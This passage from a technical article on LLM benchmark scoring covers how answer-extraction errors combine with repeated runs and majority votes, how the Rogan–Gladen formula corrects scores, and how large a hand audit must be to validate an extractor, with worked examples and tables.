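In a vote, the most common answer among the $K$ runs becomes the answer to the question, and the evaluator marks it once. This measures something different from averaging. Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly with probability $p$. With three runs, the vote is right with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

which is 78 percent when $p$ is 70 percent. This explains why the voting method in Indeed's simulation never covered the true figure. Its intervals surrounded the accuracy of the vote, which was well above that of a single run.

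Voting and averaging also respond differently to extraction errors. The table shows four invented cases with five runs each. A vote counts as right if at least three runs earn the point, and "any run" counts a question as solved if at least one run earns it.

| Case | Average | Vote | Any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right 70% of the time, perfect extractor | 70.0% | 83.7% | 99.8% |
| Model right 30% of the time, perfect extractor | 30.0% | 16.3% | 83.2% |
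| Model always right, extractor misses a random 10% of responses | 90.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Model always right, extractor misses every response to 10% of questions | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Averaging gives 90 percent in both of the last two cases, so it doesn't correct missed answers. Voting corrects nearly all the random misses, because the extractor rarely misses the same question in three runs. It can't correct the misses in the last row, where something about the question or the answer's format makes the extractor fail every time. For example, the comma-deleting parser described earlier will misread a French answer of "12,00" in every run where the model writes it that way.

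Repeated runs can show whether an extractor's misses are random or tied to particular questions. If an extractor misses a random 10 percent of responses, about 59 percent of questions will have no unreadable response in five runs, about 33 percent will have exactly one, and only one in 100,000 will have five. If many questions have five unreadable responses, the misses are tied to the questions, and further runs waste money until someone fixes the extraction pattern, the template or the token limit. This count doesn't include misreadings that return a wrong but valid answer.

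Voting can also make extraction errors worse. Suppose a model answers C in three runs and B in two, but the extractor can't read two of the C responses. If the vote ignores those two responses, B wins by two to one.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | C | C | C | B | B | C |
| Extracted answer | C | none | none | B | B | B |

If the reference answer is C, the vote's result changes from right to wrong, and the average falls from 60 to 20 percent. If the reference answer is B, the vote is wrongly scored as correct, while the average stays at 40 percent because the unreadable C responses would have been wrong anyway.

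The outcome depends on the rule for unreadable responses. Ignoring them gives B. Counting them together as votes for "none" produces a tie with B, and requiring three matching votes gives no answer.

A less extreme extractor can also cause such flips. If each of the three C responses has a 30 percent chance of being unreadable and the B responses are always readable, C wins 34 percent of the time, B wins 22 percent and the rest are ties. Such uneven losses can happen when one answer takes longer to reach, so its responses hit the token limit more often, or when it needs a notation that the regex doesn't cover. With averaging, the same 30 percent loss would lower the score from 60 to 42 percent, which is a serious error but can't reverse the model's preferred answer.

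Counting a question as solved if any run solves it inflates scores far more. Atil and colleagues calculated this score and a stricter one that counts a question only if every run solves it. For GPT-4o on college mathematics, the two scores were 88 and 44 percent, with a median of 69. No run achieved either score. A model that guesses at random among four options would get 94 percent of questions right at least once in ten runs.

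Extraction errors accumulate over repeated runs, whether a benchmark reports the share of questions solved in at least one run or in every run. If the extractor gives false credit to a random 2 percent of wrong responses, a model that is always wrong will be credited with solving about 18 percent of questions at least once in ten runs. If it misses a random 10 percent of correct responses, a model that is always right will pass all ten runs on only about 35 percent of questions.

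Pinhanez and colleagues suggest that the model decline to answer unless at least nine of ten runs agree. At temperature 1, Llama-3 8B Instruct met this condition on half of the MMLU-Redux questions and got 86 percent of those right, compared with 61.6 percent of all questions. The rule filters out unstable answers, but it does not catch errors from an extractor that takes the same wrong letter from all ten responses.

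Indeed advises combining runs the way the finished product will. Majority-vote accuracy is the right measure for a system that asks the model five times and uses the most common answer. If the system asks only once, average accuracy is the right measure, and reporting the vote instead overstates the accuracy users will get.

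## How large the error is and how to correct for it

Repeated runs leave most extraction error in place, so an evaluator has to measure it and correct for it. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, the share of its responses that a careful reader would mark right. Let $s$ be the chance that the scoring program marks a right response as right, and $f$ the chance that it marks a wrong response as right. The expected score $p$ is then

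$$p = a\,s+(1-a)\,f$$

The first term counts correct responses that are marked correct, and the second counts wrong responses that are marked correct. Here $f$ is a share of the wrong responses only, whereas in the section on label matching it was a share of all responses.

If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and the program misses 5 percent of its right answers and credits 2 percent of its wrong ones, the score is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.02$, or 76.4 percent. The error is

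$$p-a=(1-a)f-a(1-s)$$

The error is zero when $a=f/(f+1-s)$, which is about 29 percent for these rates. Models below this accuracy get scores that are too high, while models above it get scores that are too low, by an amount that grows with accuracy. This accuracy can be much higher for a lenient grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model judge that accepts 30 percent of wrong responses and rejects 10 percent of right ones, and so overstates every accuracy below 75 percent.

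Solving the first equation for $a$ gives the correction:

$$a=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, $(0.764-0.02)/(0.95-0.02)$ is 0.80 again. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect medical test. Papers on model judges usually write it in terms of sensitivity, $s$, and specificity, $1-f$.

The correction fails when $s$ and $f$ are equal, because the program's verdicts carry no information about which responses are right. When they are close, dividing by $s-f$ magnifies every error in the inputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with a judge that was right 60 percent of the time on both right and wrong responses. For that judge, the correction gave intervals about ten times wider than those of better methods. Dividing by $s-f$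 multiplies the variance by 25 in that case, but only by 1.3 for an extractor with $s=0.90$ and $f=0.02$. For most extractors, the main danger is therefore using a wrong value of $s$ or $f$.

The formula also gives impossible results when the score is below $f$ or above $s$, returning an accuracy below 0 or above 100 percent. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automatic monitor for transaction agents, describes a batch in which the monitor flagged nothing. No correction can recover the true failure rate from a reported rate of zero. The study had measured its monitor's sensitivity per type of failure but needed it per turn of conversation, and it warns against mixing the two. Similarly, benchmark error rates measured on single responses don't apply to a score from a majority vote over five runs.

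### Wrong text, right verdict

An extractor usually has a much smaller $f$ than $1-s$, even if it misreads right and wrong responses equally often. Suppose it returns the wrong option for a share $e$ of all responses, and its stray picks fall evenly on the other $k-1$ options. A misread right response always loses its point, and a misread wrong one gains a point only if the stray letter happens to be the reference. Therefore

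$$s=1-e,\qquad f=\frac{e}{k-1}$$

When $e$ is 10 percent, $f$ is 3.3 percent with four options, 10 percent with two labels, and close to zero with numerical answers.

When an extractor misreads one wrong answer as another, the verdict is still right, which is why verdicts were more accurate than extractions in the xFinder tests. This happens less often as models improve, because they give fewer wrong answers. With four options and 10 percent of answers misread at random as one of the other three, 93.3 percent of verdicts are right for a model with 50 percent accuracy, and 90.3 percent for a model with 95 percent accuracy.

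In practice, stray picks are unlikely to be spread evenly across the options. A model that works through the options often discusses the right one before rejecting it, so an extractor that takes a letter from the reasoning may match the reference answer more than a third of the time.

### How a ranking reverses

Suppose the extractor copes well with the phrasing of model B but not with that of model A.

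| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy $a$ | 80% | 76% |
| Right responses scored right, $s$ | 90% | 99% |
| Wrong responses scored right, $f$ | 2% | 2% |
| Expected score $p$ | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Model A's true accuracy is 4 points higher than Model B's, but its measured score is 3.3 points lower. Model B scores higher once the extractor misses about 6 percent of Model A's correct answers.

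If the extractor missed 10 percent of both models' right answers, A would score 72.4 percent and B 68.9 percent, in the right order and with nearly the right gap. Errors that differ between models therefore matter most for a leaderboard. Correcting both models with one average error rate leaves them in the wrong order. With $s=0.945$ for both, the corrected accuracies are 76.1 percent for A and 79.7 percent for B.

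Published error rates differ widely between models. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that on MMLU-Pro, their regex found no answer in 1.3 percent of responses from Gemma-3 27B, 6.0 percent from Llama-3 70B, 16.1 percent from Llama-3 8B and 47.4 percent from Llama-3 3B. Nowak and colleagues found that the main extraction rule for the same benchmark matched more than 95 percent of responses from most models, but only about 70 to 80 percent from two DeepSeek models, and the remaining responses required looser rules.

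The share of unreadable responses differs from $1-s$ because many of them contain no right answer. Extraction failed on an average of 7.8 percent of Llama-3 8B's responses over six multiple-choice benchmarks, but this lowered its score by only 0.9 points because about one in nine of the unreadable responses was right.

### Extraction error and sampling error

For a model with 90 percent accuracy on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, the choice of questions gives a standard error of about 0.8 points. If an extractor marks 2 percent of wrong answers as right ($f=2$ percent), missing 1.1 percent of right answers also lowers the score by about 0.8 points. Missing 5 percent lowers it by 4.3 points, or about five standard errors. Scores from Verma's three extraction rules differed by more than 40 standard errors on the same saved responses.

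Ten times as many questions would reduce the standard error to 0.26 points and leave the 4.3 points as they are.

Error analyses can miss extraction error because a regex always gives the same verdict on the same text. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) splits evaluation error into three parts, which come from the limited number of questions, the limited number of responses per question and the random variation of the verifier. The third part is zero for any deterministic verifier, even a regex that misreads "72 clips" every time. Qian and He point out that more verifier samples cannot remove bias in the verifier. The variance formula for repeated runs has no term for this bias either.

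### What a small hand audit can establish

A common way to validate an extractor is to read a sample of responses and count the extraction errors. Suppose someone checks 100 random responses and finds none. If the true error rate were 3 percent, this would still happen 4.8 percent of the time, since $0.97^{100}\approx0.048$. An error rate of up to about 3 percent is therefore still plausible. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 responses with no extraction errors.

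For samples that do contain errors, auditors can use the Wilson interval, which *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025) uses for a medical benchmark. For an observed error rate $\hat e$ in $n$ responses, it is

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat e+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95 percent confidence.

| Errors found | Responses read | 95 percent interval for the error rate |
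|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 to 3.7% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.6 to 7.0% |
| 3 | 200 | 0.5 to 4.3% |

The first row gives 3.7 percent and not 3 because the interval is two-sided, which makes it slightly more cautious.

The third row describes a published audit from Hakim (2026), *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks. On 115 of the questions, small models outscored large ones by an average of 28.4 points. Hakim attributes this to large models writing too much. In a supporting experiment, asking for brief answers raised large models' accuracy on these questions by 26.3 points. A hand check of 200 random responses found that 98.5 percent of the answers had been extracted correctly.

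The audit is reasonable evidence about the average response, but the paper's claim is about a gap between models on selected questions. A sample of 200 responses across 31 models includes only six or seven per model. Of the 46,035 responses, 1,265 are answers to the 115 questions by the 11 models that Hakim counts as large. A random sample of 200 would contain about five or six of those 1,265.

At the audit's error rate of 1.5 percent, the extractor would have misread about 690 responses. About 360 missed correct answers among those 1,265 responses would produce the whole 28.4-point gap. The paper doesn't show that the errors are concentrated there, but there are two reasons to check. Selecting questions on which large models scored badly also selects any questions on which the extractor misread their answers. And the GSM8K pattern accepts a number after an equals sign, which is risky in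 long worked solutions. Shorter answers are both less rambling and easier to extract correctly, so the brevity experiment fits both explanations. Reading 100 large-model responses to the selected questions under each prompt would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, and used a regex to extract the number of the chosen answer. To check the regex, they read 100 responses from each model. It was right on all 100 for 16 of the models and on 98 for Llama 3.1 8B.

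An audit like this would catch the fault in the ranking example. The extractor gives a wrong verdict on 8.4 percent of model A's responses, so the chance of finding no wrong verdicts in 100 responses is about 1 in 6,500. The audit can't rule out smaller differences, because the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent for each of the 16 clean results and 7 percent for Llama's. On a leaderboard where neighbours are a point apart, that would be too uncertain to confirm the order.

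An audit gives weaker evidence when a person reads only a few of the extractions. For *LogicSkills*, a benchmark of formal logic, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) used GPT-4o to extract the answers and then to check 100 of the extractions. GPT-4o flagged five. A person read those five and ten of the others, and found one clear failure and one ambiguous case. The paper reports an accuracy of 98 to 99 percent, but nobody read the other 85 responses. Taken alone, the ten unflagged cases that a person read are consistent with an error rate as high as about 26 percent among the unflagged. The true rate is probably far lower, because GPT-4o's check provides some evidence, but the same model may well overlook its own mistakes.

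*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports 98.7 percent successful extraction and 0.9 percent false positives in a hand check of 500 responses sampled across tasks and model families. Neither figure corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 500, so they may be weighted averages, and readers can't compute a confidence interval without the counts. The paper attributes the extraction failures to contradictory answers, extreme length and endless repetition, and justifies excluding them from the accuracy on the grounds that they are genuine model problems. But if the model is at fault, the response should count as wrong.

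### An audit that supports a correction

A count of extraction mistakes doesn't give $s$ and $f$, since it mixes both directions and includes misreadings that don't change the verdict. An audit that can correct a score needs a few more steps:

1. Save every response in full, along with the extracted text, the verdict and the rule that matched.
2. Decide in advance what counts as the model's answer, especially when a response contradicts itself.
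3. For each model, draw one random sample from the responses scored right and another from those scored wrong.
4. Ask people to read the samples without seeing the model's name or the program's verdict.
5. Correct each model's score with its own sample.
6. Calculate the uncertainty from both the audit and the benchmark questions.

Sampling the responses scored wrong and those scored right separately makes the reading more efficient. If model A answers 1,000 questions, 80 of the 276 responses scored wrong are actually right, while only 4 of the 724 scored right are actually wrong. A reader would find about 29 scoring errors in 100 responses from the scored-wrong group, compared with about 8 in 100 drawn at random from all responses. For this model, about 70 percent of the reading should go to the scored-wrong group.

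Sampling by verdict gives the share of truly right responses within each group. Call it $u$ among those scored right and $v$ among those scored wrong. The corrected accuracy is

$$\hat a=p\,u+(1-p)\,v$$

and the two error rates follow from it:

$$\hat s=\frac{p\,u}{\hat a},\qquad \hat f=\frac{p\,(1-u)}{1-\hat a}$$

Putting these into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the same $\hat a$. The table applies this to the two models, using invented audit results close to what their true error rates would produce.

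| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Truly right among 100 scored right | 99 | 99 |
| Truly right among 100 scored wrong | 29 | 3 |
| Estimated $s$ | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Estimated $f$ | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Corrected accuracy | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Standard error from the audit | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |

The correction restores A's lead, at 4.0 points. For this fixed set of questions, the standard error of the gap is about 1.7 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 7.3. Each estimate of $f$ rests on a single error and is therefore very rough, but false credit is so rare that this hardly affects the result.

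The reader could also estimate A's accuracy without the program, from 200 random responses. For new questions of the same kind, the standard error would be 2.8 points, compared with 1.8 for the combined method. The combined method's advantage depends on the quality of the scoring program. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. Extractors for short answers usually have an easier task.

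The correction rightly leaves real failures marked wrong. After Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model on two other logic tasks, its accuracy at judging arguments fell from 36.7 to 21.3 percent, and the share of its responses that selected an option fell from 97.3 to 61.0 percent. If a careful reader finds no answer in the rest either, those responses are correctly scored as wrong.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

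A corrected score has two sources of uncertainty, the benchmark questions and the audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both with a bootstrap. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points, and checked the judge on 164 labelled pairs, where it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap repetitions resampled the study's 82 papers, redrew the two success rates at random to reflect their small samples, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. For a benchmark, the same method would resample questions instead of papers.

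Redrawing the rates this way goes wrong after a clean audit. If the reader found no errors in 100 responses, every redraw also contains none, and the calculation treats the extractor as perfect. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing each error rate from a Beta distribution, a range of plausible values that allows for errors the sample didn't contain. For $x$ errors in $n$ responses, its version is

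$$\mathrm{Beta}\left(x+\tfrac12,\;n-x+\tfrac12\right)$$

After a clean audit of 100, the draws extend up to about 2.5 percent.

The same study shows that a correction can also overshoot. It used an automatic scorer to compare two experimental conditions and corrected each one separately, which reduced the gap between them from 11.3 to 3.2 points. The study describes this as close to the 7.0 points found by its main rater, a language model. But the correction barely brought the gap closer to the rater's figure, from 4.3 points above it to 3.8 points below. Such results can also depend on a few labels, and in another of the study's comparisons, changing 7 of 600 labels would have reduced the gap to zero.

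Even a correction that removes bias can leave too much uncertainty to rank models. In Lee and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena, people's votes on 10 percent of the comparisons brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, but the 95 percent intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide.

### Reusing an audit

Reading hundreds of responses for every new model takes a lot of work, so an evaluator may want to reuse an old audit, in which case the choice of formula matters. Chen and colleagues prove that using the shares within each verdict, $u$ and $v$, gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the audited responses are a random sample of the ones being scored. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate based on $u$ and $v$ is biased when the audit comes from responses with a different accuracy.

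$v$ depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the extractor. With $s=0.90$ and $f=0.02$, 29 percent of the responses scored wrong are actually right if the model's accuracy is 80 percent, but only 6 percent are if its accuracy is 40 percent. A checker for database queries in Lee (2026), *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, may show the same effect. It rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers it passed on one set of questions were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 it passed on another. The second set is small, so chance could explain part of the difference.

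The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when accuracy changes, because $s$ and $f$ describe how the program treats right and wrong responses. But reusing them for a new model assumes that the program treats its responses like the old model's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this assumption judge invariance. It is a poor assumption for a regex, because failure rates differ so much even within the Llama-3 family. Reusing $s$ and $f$ is safer for a new run of the same model with the same prompt.

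When an audit finds many errors of one kind, the evaluator should fix the extraction rule and rescore the saved responses before correcting the score. The evaluator should then audit the new rule on a fresh sample, because it will look more accurate than it is on the responses that prompted the fix.
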